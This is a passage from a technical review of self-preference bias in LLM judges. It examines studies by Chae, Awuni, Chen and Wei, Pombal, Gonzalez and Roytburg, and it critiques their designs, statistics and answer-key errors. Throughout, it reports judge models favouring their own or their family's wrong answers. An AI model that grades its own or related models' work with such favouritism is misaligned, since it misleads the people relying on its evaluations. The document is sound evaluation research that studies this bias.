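If every judge scores every answer, researchers can estimate quality from the judges' combined scores without a separate reference. Chae and colleagues did this with sets of story ingredients. Their regression includes a severity term for each judge and a quality term for each model that selected ingredients. Self-preference is the extra score a judge gives its own selections after accounting for both terms.

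This regression has no sensitivity term, which affected its estimate of self-preference. Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. A judge that gives everything nearly the same score will seem to favor its own selections if the other judges rate them low. Excluding these two judges reduced the average self-preference from 0.18 points on the seven-point scale to the 0.003 reported earlier.

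Judges can also differ in self-preference when their average is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge, the average across all ten was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (95% range −0.08 to 0.44). The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so some may well favor themselves while others do the reverse.

### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

Awuni and colleagues avoid differences of scale by using pairwise comparisons. They took answers to 194 prompts from four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers, so the study measures preference for the judge's family rather than for the judge's own answers.

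Each comparison has one point of support to distribute. The winner gets it, or each side gets half if the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. Every judge therefore gives the four families an average of 0.5, and none can be more lenient than another. The average support that judge j gives family c is

P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc.

Here b_c is how much better or worse family c does than average with the four judges together, and g_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the four families. The g terms sum to zero over the families for each judge, and over the judges for each family.

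Imagine a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family. The obvious measure of bias stays within a row: it takes a judge's support for its own family f and subtracts its average support for the other three. Since the terms add up to zero, the other three have an average b of −b_f/3 and an average g of −g_ff/3, and the result is

row-wise difference = (4/3)(b_f + g_ff).

The family's quality, b_f, is still in the formula, which explains why this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead stay within a column. They take the same judge's support for its family and subtract the other judges' average support for that family. Both figures contain b_f, which cancels:

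column-wise difference = (4/3)g_ff.

The measured support shows how much the choice matters.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Its own judge's average support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

The column-wise difference is how many more points a judge gives its own family than the other judges give that family. It is positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 (95% range 5.3 to 8.4). Qwen's judge gives Qwen 16 points more than it gives the other families, but only 7.6 points more than the other judges give Qwen (0.620 against 0.544). Yi's judge gives Yi about as much support as it gives the other families, yet this is also 7.6 points more than the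 other judges give Yi. Measured this way, the difference no longer rises with the families' ability (the correlation is −0.24).

Part of that lift comes from the other judges. When they favor their own families, they give this one less support, which widens the difference. The judges' support for their own families averages 0.551, about 5 points above the neutral 0.5. This matters most for Llama. If each judge's extra support for its own family comes equally from the other three, the lifts imply that Llama's judge favors its family by only about 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, while the other three judges favor theirs by 6 or 7.

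The crossed design also removes the false effect of a noisy reference. Each answer goes to one related judge and three unrelated ones, so the related and unrelated groups contain the same answers. The quality gap Δ between the groups is therefore zero, which makes the false effect, β(1 − ρ)Δ, zero as well.

This balance makes one of the study's checks less informative than it seems. Awuni and colleagues had researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and used 248 pairs on which two annotators agreed. They then measured the effect of a shared family on a judge's support. The coefficient was 0.370 without controlling for the human verdict and 0.382 with that control, which they took as evidence that quality differences don't explain the effect. But the human verdict on a pair is the same whichever model is judging, so it couldn't have explained a difference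 between judges, and even perfect labels would have left the coefficient roughly where it was. A more useful check would be to test whether the related judge's extra support goes to answers that people also prefer.

An answer's predictability does vary from judge to judge, so it can explain such a difference. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Some other property could lead a related judge both to predict an answer more easily and to rate it higher, and they measured predictability only over the first 400 characters.

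The order of the answers affected the verdicts more than family did. Judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and Gemma's judge did so in 78.8%. Random error alone can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's judge must often have chosen by position. Each reversed pair counts as a tie, which hides any family preference in it. The average lift was 21.1 points on the pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are a selected sample that gives more weight to Qwen's steadier judge.

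Even the 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in a top ten that Awuni and colleagues took from AlpacaEval, though the two quantities are not strictly comparable. They also found that a panel in which one judge was related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these differences, because judges also disagree for other reasons. A panel of Gemma alone differed from the balanced one in 58.3% of comparisons, and the researchers attribute much of that to Gemma's tendency to choose the first answer.

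The result held when smaller models repeated the judging at full numerical precision, with an average lift of 6.6 points. The lift depends more on which model families take part, and falls to 3.7 points without Qwen's judge. The prompts were open-ended requests in English, and all four families date from 2024, so current judges may behave differently.

A bias that all four judges share raises b_c and is mistaken for quality, as it would be with an uninvolved panel. The column-wise difference also can't show which judge is right. Suppose Qwen's judge accepts an unusual proof by a Qwen model and the other three judges reject it. Qwen's lift rises by the same amount whether the proof is valid and the three judges wrongly rejected it, or the proof is invalid and Qwen's judge made the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Telling these cases apart requires checking the proof.

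## What tasks with checkable answers add

Researchers can check answers to some tasks, called verifiable tasks, without asking any model or person for an opinion. A program can extract the final answer from a response and compare it with an answer key. For code, a test suite runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps.

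These checks ignore style and authorship, so they can't reproduce a panel's preference for bulleted lists. People still have to write the key, choose the test inputs or translate the question into formal language, and a mistake at that stage becomes a mistake in the reference labels. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) note in *QEDBENCH* that proof checkers guarantee correctness but need so much expert labor that their datasets stay small.

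When a judge compares two answers, an answer key settles the comparison only if exactly one of them is right. If both are right, the judge may prefer its own answer because it explains the solution more clearly, and the key can't show whether that is a good reason. If both are wrong, neither choice is correct. Researchers therefore exclude these items. On the remaining items, if quality means correctness, the key shows the sign of the quality gap δ from the earlier formula, but not its size. A judge that picks the wrong answer has either made a mistake or chosen on some basis other than correctness.

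### Eleven judges and seven opponents

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used this approach on a large scale. (They are a different team from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who devised the DBG score.) Their eleven judges were five Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which makes the judges easier to compare. The opponents ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

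The questions came from three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems with a definite final answer. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the researchers sampled 1,000 of these questions. MBPP+ has short Python programming tasks with tests. The judges saw both answers in both orders, without the authors' names or the answer key, and could declare a tie. If only one order produced a winner, that winner stood. If the two orders produced different winners, the result was a tie.

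The researchers defined two measures, both restricted to items with exactly one right answer:

- The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's choices of its own answer in which that answer was the right one. Its denominator is the number of times the judge picked itself.
- The harmful self-preference propensity is the share of items won by the opponent on which the judge still picked itself. Its denominator is the number of items on which only the opponent was right.

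In a hypothetical example, a strong judge and a weaker opponent answer 500 problems, and exactly one of them is right on 210.

| | Judge picks itself | Judge picks the opponent | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's answer is right | 190 | 6 | 4 | 200 |
| Only the opponent's answer is right | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The judge picked its own answer 198 times and was right in 190 of those cases, so the legitimate ratio is 96%. But it picked its own answer on 8 of the 10 items it got wrong, a harmful propensity of 80%. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't have to add up to 100%, and a strong judge can have high values on both.

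### What the strongest judges did

The models that solved more problems were better at judging them. The correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On MATH500 items with one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B picked it 92.4% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 52.0%.

When the strongest models picked their own answers, they were usually right. On MATH500 the legitimate ratio was 97.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 96.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the other benchmarks it was between 81% and 89% for both models. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that strong models favor their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

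This result is partly due to how often strong models win. In the example above, a judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would be right on 200 of 210 items. Its legitimate ratio and judging accuracy would both be 95%, compared with 91% accuracy for the judge in the table. Something similar happened in the real data when Qwen2.5-72B compared its MATH500 answers with those of Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. It picked its own answer every time only Mistral was right, yet its judging accuracy was 98.8% and its legitimate ratio was 99.1%. A high legitimate ratio shows that a model's preference for itself does little damage against weak opponents, but not that the model can recognize a better answer.

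The harmful propensity measures that ability directly, and the strongest models did badly on it. When only the opponent was right, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Over all comparisons, including those with two right or two wrong answers, it picked its own about 55% and 52% of the time. On both benchmarks, models that solved more problems tended to have a higher harmful propensity. The trend was weaker on MBPP+, where Llama-3.1-8B had a slightly higher propensity than Qwen2.5-72B. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret the pattern as overconfidence and warn that strong judges may dismiss better answers from other models.

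The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is a plain average of seven rates, one for each opponent. Five are 100%, while the rates against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small are 53.3% and 50.0%. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100% rate probably comes from only a few problems, yet it counts as much as the rate against GPT-4o.

The results for Qwen2.5-14B show how much this could matter. The rates at which it picked itself against six of the opponents fit counts of 4 of 5, 5 of 6, 5 of 7, 7 of 30, 1 of 6 and 5 of 12. The seventh rate is 100%, which fits any count. The six rates average 53%, but if those counts are right, the model picked itself on only 27 of the 66 problems, or 41%.

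The published tables also don't seem to handle ties in the same way. Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on 1.2% of the 500 MATH500 problems, or 6 times, but its harmful propensity against GPT-4o is 36.3%, which would require at least 29 such choices. The exact rates, and comparisons between the harmful propensity and the overall rate, therefore need caution. The finding that strong judges often stand by their wrong answers is more reliable, since Qwen2.5-72B did so about half the time even against its two strongest opponents on MATH500.

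### Reasoning before the verdict

In these tests the judges had to give an immediate, single-letter verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues then let some of them reason in writing first. They also tested DeepSeek's Qwen- and Llama-based reasoning models, which write much longer chains of reasoning. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) before its verdict, and the corresponding reasoning model wrote about 800.

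| Harmful propensity | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, short reasoning first | 56.2% | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, long reasoning | 34.6% | 55.9% | 5.4% |

The average fell at each step for all five groups of models on all three benchmarks. The first step is the cleaner comparison, because the same model judges the same answers with and without reasoning. In the second step, both the judge and the answers it wrote are different. Against Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on MBPP+, the reasoning model's rate was 2.3%, which is possible only if there were at least 43 tasks that only Phi solved. Qwen2.5-32B's rate was 56.3%, which is possible with as few as 16. So the reasoning model may have failed more tasks, perhaps with more obvious mistakes, and that alone could make its failures easier to recognize.

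Reasoning could lower the harmful propensity just by making a judge more accurate on all models' answers. Roytburg and colleagues later reexamined both the harmful propensity and the benefit of reasoning with this possibility in mind. Distinguishing greater accuracy from reduced favoritism requires comparing a judge's mistakes on its own answers with its mistakes on other models' answers.

### Judging one requirement at a time

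Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made that comparison. Their judges marked whether a single answer met a single requirement, rather than comparing two answers. A list of such requirements is called a rubric. Developers increasingly use rubrics because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for taste than a request to name the better answer.

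A program checked the requirements in two of the three datasets. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. From LiveCodeBench, the researchers used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and asked the judges whether each solution would pass each test. The third dataset, HealthBench, has medical conversations and human-written requirements, some of them subjective. No program can check those requirements, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judge models as the reference.

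The measure covers only cases where an answer fails a requirement. It is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers in these cases, divided by the average rate at which it wrongly passes answers from models outside its family. A judge that is equally lenient toward all models scores 1.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges scored clearly above 1, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.78) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (20.15). On IFEval, only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) did. Objective requirements did not remove the bias, but its size depended heavily on the task. In a separate test on IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because if reasoning helps a judge catch its own and other models' mistakes equally, the harmful propensity falls but this ratio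 stays the same.

GPT-5's score of 20 partly reflects its accuracy as a judge. It gave the right verdict on 97% of LiveCodeBench tests. Since it can't wrongly pass more than 100% of its own failures, a ratio of 20 means it wrongly passed fewer than 5% of the failures by unrelated models. With a denominator that small, a modest number of mistakes on its own code can produce a very large ratio. The reported 95% range of 16.6 to 24.6 is probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated it by resampling individual test verdicts, and a single bug can make a program fail many of the roughly 32 tests per problem.

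Strong models could also get high scores because their mistakes are subtler. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5's ratios were still 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4. But the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is not clearly different from 1.

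This check measures how hard a program is to judge for the average judge, not for the judge that wrote it. If GPT-5 misread a problem while writing its code, it may misread the problem the same way when judging, while the other judges easily find the error. The result would look like favoritism even if GPT-5 had no preference for its own code.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

An answer key usually covers only the final answer. One model can reach the right answer through invalid steps, while another reasons well but makes a slip at the end. A judge that prefers the second solution is marked wrong, although a teacher might agree with the judge. Gonzalez and colleagues cite research in which advanced models reached correct final answers by using shortcuts or inventing premises.

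Models can guess on multiple-choice questions, which makes a right answer with a poor explanation more likely. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in every case where it was wrong and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the right letter. That counts as a harmful propensity of 100%, but some of the small model's right letters may have come with poor explanations. The judges had to assess the quality of the answers and saw any accompanying explanations, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable.

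Proofs avoid this problem because the reasoning is the answer. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models attempt 272 university-level proof problems, which produced more than 1,300 proofs. Because the proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, they were graded by 48 experts rather than a proof checker. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs.

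The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. These opposite errors partly canceled in the overall rate, as the panel's did in the DBG experiments.

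Favoritism explained little of this leniency. After controlling for the experts' scores and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that being in the same model family as the proof's author changed a judge's score by between −0.014 and +0.033 points. The judges had trouble finding gaps in proofs regardless of who wrote them. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

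GPT-5.2 Pro helped draft the grading rubrics, which could have biased the standard toward its own tendencies. The experts repeatedly revised the drafts to match their own criteria, and the researchers cite the small family effects as further evidence against such a bias. But those effects are averages over families, so they can't rule out that the drafts influenced the experts' grading in some way.

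### Too few failures, and the step to open-ended work

Measuring the harmful propensity requires items that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right. Such items become rare as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46.

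None of the other four agents solved the one problem that Astra missed. If Astra judged its own answers against theirs, no item would have a correct opponent and an incorrect Astra, so its harmful propensity would be undefined. Its legitimate ratio would automatically be 100%, even if it picked itself without reading the answers. Researchers can look for harder problems, but people also find it hardest to write reliable answer keys for those.

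Chen, Wei and colleagues give two reasons to expect their findings to apply to essays, advice and other responses that have no answer key. First, the causes they suspect, such as a preference for familiar text, come from the model and its training rather than from the task. Second, open-ended responses often have parts that can be right or wrong, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test either on essays.

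Findings from tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to open-ended ones. A model judging a mathematics answer can solve the problem again and compare results, so it may favor its own wrong answer if it repeats the mistake. An essay has no single result to reproduce, so this cause of self-preference may be weaker for essays, while a preference for familiar style may matter more. The size of the bias differs greatly even between IFEval and LiveCodeBench, although programs check the answers in both. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference on requirements about communication than on those about accuracy, but they used a vote of models as the reference.

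Even within university mathematics, a judge's errors vary by field. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs on average 0.36 points higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts, apparently because they penalized proofs for omitting steps that specialists usually leave out. A judge that has passed a test in one field may therefore need to be tested again before it is used in another.

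### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 5% of them. A judge that is right 90% of the time makes 100 real mistakes. On the 50 questions with a wrong key it is right about 45 times, and it loses credit each time. The benchmark therefore reports about 145 mistakes, of which 45 are unfair. (If there are only two possible verdicts, the judge's 5 real mistakes on those questions match the wrong key and earn credit, so the total is 140.)

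As a judge gets more accurate, a larger share of its reported mistakes are actually correct judgments. Over 1,000 judgments, a judge that is right 99% of the time makes 10 real mistakes and unfairly loses credit about 50 times, so about five of every six reported mistakes are not real.

Wrong keys can also make a judge's harmful self-preference look higher than it is. Suppose a judge gets 10 items wrong that its opponent gets right, and picks its own answer on 5 of them, a propensity of 50%. If there are also 4 items where the judge was right but the key was wrong and the opponent matched the key, and the judge correctly picks its own answer on all 4, its measured propensity rises to 9 of 14, or 64%. This is more likely with multiple-choice questions, where an opponent can match a wrong key by guessing, than with problems that ask for a number.

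*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such errors are. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error.

| Type of error | Estimated share of MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one right option | 1.54% |
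| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |
| No right option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The answer key is wrong on only 1.42% of questions, well below the 5% in the example. Including questions with no right option or more than one brings the total to 3.58%. A random sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, like the one Chen, Wei and colleagues used, would have about 14 wrong keys and 15 questions with several right options. These are too few to explain all of Qwen2.5-72B's harmful self-preference on MMLU, though they could matter for opponents that won only a few dozen items.

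The errors are also spread unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error, and in 33 of those the answer key was wrong. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, GPT-4o's score in virology rose from 60% to 91%. If a researcher tested judges mainly on virology, the results would reflect errors in the key more than the judges' accuracy.

Even with a correct answer key, scores can be wrong if the program comparing answers with the key makes mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Of 308 cases, 194 came from a faulty question or key, and 95 came from a grading program that rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

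On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, where faulty questions are more common, so these shares don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. But the harmful propensity likewise depends on apparent failures by a strong model. Requiring an opponent to match the key removes many faulty items, because few opponents will match a wrong number. It doesn't remove cases in which both models were right but only the opponent wrote the answer in a form the grader accepted.

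Chandra and colleagues tried to avoid such difficulties by asking for numerical answers. They could have used a model judge to compare algebraic expressions, but they considered the judge another source of error. An automated review still found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers adjusted the answer key to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen.

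Some of the answers in the key were also wrong. Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems besides the one it finally missed. When the researchers consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right. A judge that had sided with Astra against the original key would have been right but would have looked biased or mistaken.

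Correcting a key in this way can introduce bias. If experts recheck only the items where a strong model disagrees with them, they will miss errors that the model shares, and the corrections will mostly raise that model's score. A fairer procedure would also recheck a random sample of items where the model and the key agree. Some experts in *TheoPhysEval* used AI tools to work out their solutions, so parts of the key may depend on models even though people supplied it.

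## Telling favouritism from ordinary judging errors

Even a perfect reference label doesn't show why a judge chose wrongly. A judge that picks at random can get a high DBG score. If it picks its own answers half the time and they deserve to win 10% of the time, it shows 40 points of apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 41.7 points could have come about in much the same way.

### Two kinds of error in one score

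Roytburg and colleagues separate the items that a judge's answer deserved to win from those it deserved to lose. Their formula has three ingredients:

- A is the judge's accuracy, the share of items on which its own answer is the better one.
- H is its harmful self-preference, the rate at which it picks its own answer when the other is better.
- L is its legitimate self-preference rate, the rate at which it picks its own answer when its own is better.

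The judge picks itself on a share A · L + (1 − A) · H of all items. It should have picked itself on a share A. Subtracting one from the other gives

bias = (1 − A) · H − A · (1 − L).

The first term is credit the judge wrongly gave itself, and the second is credit it wrongly withheld. For the coin-tosser, the bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40.

L and the legitimate ratio that Chen, Wei and colleagues used both count the times a judge was right to pick itself. Their ratio divides that count by the number of times the judge picked itself, while L divides it by the number of times the judge should have picked itself. Over 100 items, the coin-tosser picks itself about 50 times and is right in 5 of them, so their ratio is 10%. It deserved to win 10 items and picked itself on 5 of those, so L is 50%.

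The two terms can cancel. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win on 80% of items, and it picks its own answer 80% of the time regardless of which answer is better. Out of 100 items, it wrongly picks its own answer on 16 of the 20 it should have lost and wrongly rejects it on 16 of the 80 it should have won. Its bias is therefore zero, even though it made 32 mistakes.

Ordinary errors also shift the score in a predictable direction. If a judge makes mistakes at the same rate e on both kinds of item, then H = e and L = 1 − e, and the formula reduces to e(1 − 2A), which is positive for a model that usually loses and negative for one that usually wins. For example, a judge that deserves to win 90% of the time and errs on 10% of items seems to underrate itself by 8 percentage points.

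Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on H, which covers only the items where a vote for oneself is a mistake. But H alone doesn't measure favouritism either, since a judge that tossed a coin would score 50%. Measuring favouritism requires comparing H with the rate at which the judge would have made the same mistake if another model had written the losing answer.

### Swapping in another model's losing answer

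A matched control supplies that comparison. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an item on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's answer, according to the reference label. Record the probability that the judge gives its own answer, averaged over both orders.
2. Find a third model's answer to the same question that also lost to that opponent's answer.
3. Put the third model's answer in place of the judge's, leave everything else unchanged, and record the probability again. If several models qualify, average their results.
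4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If a judge gives its own wrong answer 60% and another model's wrong answer 55%, only the 5-point difference counts as favouritism. The judge would have made the rest of the error no matter which model wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues then run a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N, for N items). A large result means chance is unlikely to explain the judge's extra support for itself. Each difference compares two votes on the same question, so the question's difficulty affects both votes and largely cancels out.

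They applied this test to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. Some of the results are below.

| Judge and task | Probability given to its own losing answer | Excess over the control | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | −6.5 points | 2,259 |
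| Llama 4 Scout, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 35.3% | 6.5 points | 2,146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B behaves almost exactly like a judge that tosses a coin. It gives a losing answer about 50% whether or not it wrote the answer, so its high DBG score is not evidence of favouritism.

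Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%. (The 54.1% is lower than the 86% in the previous section partly because it weights every item equally, while the 86% weights every opponent equally.) The gap between its own and other models' answers ranged from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. With only 20 items, the published p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, if the items are independent. So the model probably favors its own wrong answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

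MMLU had the clearest remaining self-preference among the tasks with an answer key. Seven of the eleven judges, including all five Qwen models, still favored their own answers by a statistically significant amount. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have led models to favor certain ways of arguing, which also appear in their own answers.

### How much of the effect disappears

The main result is that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, which leaves 89.6% for ordinary error. Published descriptions of the 89.6% conflict. In the body of the paper, it is the average share of measured self-preference that judges' uncertainty explains. In the conference abstract by Roytburg and colleagues, the findings that stay significant "cover" 89.6% of the "self-preference probability mass", and in the lay summary the figure is a share of reported instances.

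The paper's main table supports only the first description. It lists the percentage by which the control reduced the original figure for each of 54 combinations of judge and task. These reductions average 89.6% without the four news summarization combinations and about 93.5% with them. The average is unweighted, so a judge with 20 items counts as much as one with more than 2,000. Reductions exceed 100% when a judge preferred the control answer to its own, and these offset cases in which self-preference remained. The 10.4% is therefore not the share of cases in which a judge showed favouritism.

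Some other figures in the text also differ from the table. The table has 21 combinations at or below zero, or 39%, while the text gives 44%. On MATH500, the table has seven such judges out of eleven, while the text gives five. Llama-3.1-8B falls from 39.1 to 6.8 on AlpacaEval in the table, but from 49 to 3.2 in the text. The abstract's claim that about half of the findings keep their statistical significance is correct, since 28 of the 54 do.

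The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. Suppose a judge wrongly picks other models' losing answers 40% of the time and its own 50% of the time. The control accounts for 80% of the judge's wrong votes for itself, but the judge still favors itself by 10 percentage points. Much of the 89.6% reduction comes from initially counting every wrong vote for oneself as self-preference. The gap between the two rates is a better guide to how biased a judge is.

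### How well the controls match

The control answer has to be as tempting as the judge's own. Two wrong answers can lose to the same opponent even though one contains a subtle slip and the other is nonsense. If the judge's mistakes are subtler than the controls', a fair judge will vote for its own wrong answers more often than for the controls and appear to favour itself. If the controls are better than the judge's answers, real favouritism may go unnoticed.

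The news summaries seem to have the second problem. The controls for GPT-4 came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 47.2% and the controls' losing summaries 70.0%. GPT-4 may be biased against its own writing, but it's at least as likely that the newer models' summaries lost by smaller margins.

Roytburg and colleagues tested the matching in several ways. A judge's win rate correlated strongly (0.85) with the average win rate of the models that supplied its controls, although two models can win equally often and still fail in different ways. Leaving out controls from the judge's own family barely changed the results. On the tasks with answer keys, they also tried two stricter rules: keeping only controls with the same wrong final answer as the judge, and keeping only the two models closest to the judge in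 accuracy.

The rule requiring the same wrong answer is especially useful because it helps separate favouritism from a mistake about the answer. A judge that wrongly answers B will tend to vote for B whoever wrote it, which can look like self-preference because its own response also says B. If the control also answered B, the mistake favours both responses equally. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-72B's average excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. A shared mistake therefore can't explain all of the self-preference in these two judges. The smaller estimates are less stable, and the estimates for four of the eleven judges changed sign between one rule and another.

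On open-ended tasks, the matching depends on labels from other models, and errors in those labels can make a judge appear to favour itself when it does not. Suppose a judge is never wrong, its answers truly beat the opponent's 80% of the time, and the labels are wrong on 10% of items. According to the labels, it loses 26 of 100 items, but it really won 8 of those. It correctly votes for itself on those 8, or 31% of its apparent losses. If a control model truly wins 50% of the time, only 5 of its 50 apparent losses are really wins, so the judge votes for the control on 10% of them. A perfect judge would therefore appear to favour itself by about 21 points, assuming the two models' results and the label errors are independent. The risk is greatest when a strong judge is compared with a weaker control, as it was with noisy reference scores in the regression.

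Roytburg and colleagues also offer indirect evidence that uncertainty drives the votes. They measured entropy, which is highest when a judge is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were about equally uncertain about the controls. But entropy doesn't show which answer a judge prefers. A judge that gives its own answer 70% and the control 30% has the same entropy in both cases, even though it favours its own answer by 40 points. Similar entropy is therefore weak evidence against favouritism.

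### Other ways of matching

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality instead of losing answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores out of ten to 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers then measured how often each model picked its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

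Eight models favored themselves, nine favored the others, and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from +30.7 points for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This agrees with Roytburg and colleagues' claim that self-preference is not a general trait of judges. The individual figures are hard to interpret, however, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Claude's negative score could mean that it underrates its own work or that the two scorers overrate it.

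Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline counts each pair of other models' answers once in each direction, so a judge that consistently prefers one answer scores one hit and one miss, whatever its reason. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. It corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but a judge that both likes and writes long answers will still appear to favor itself.

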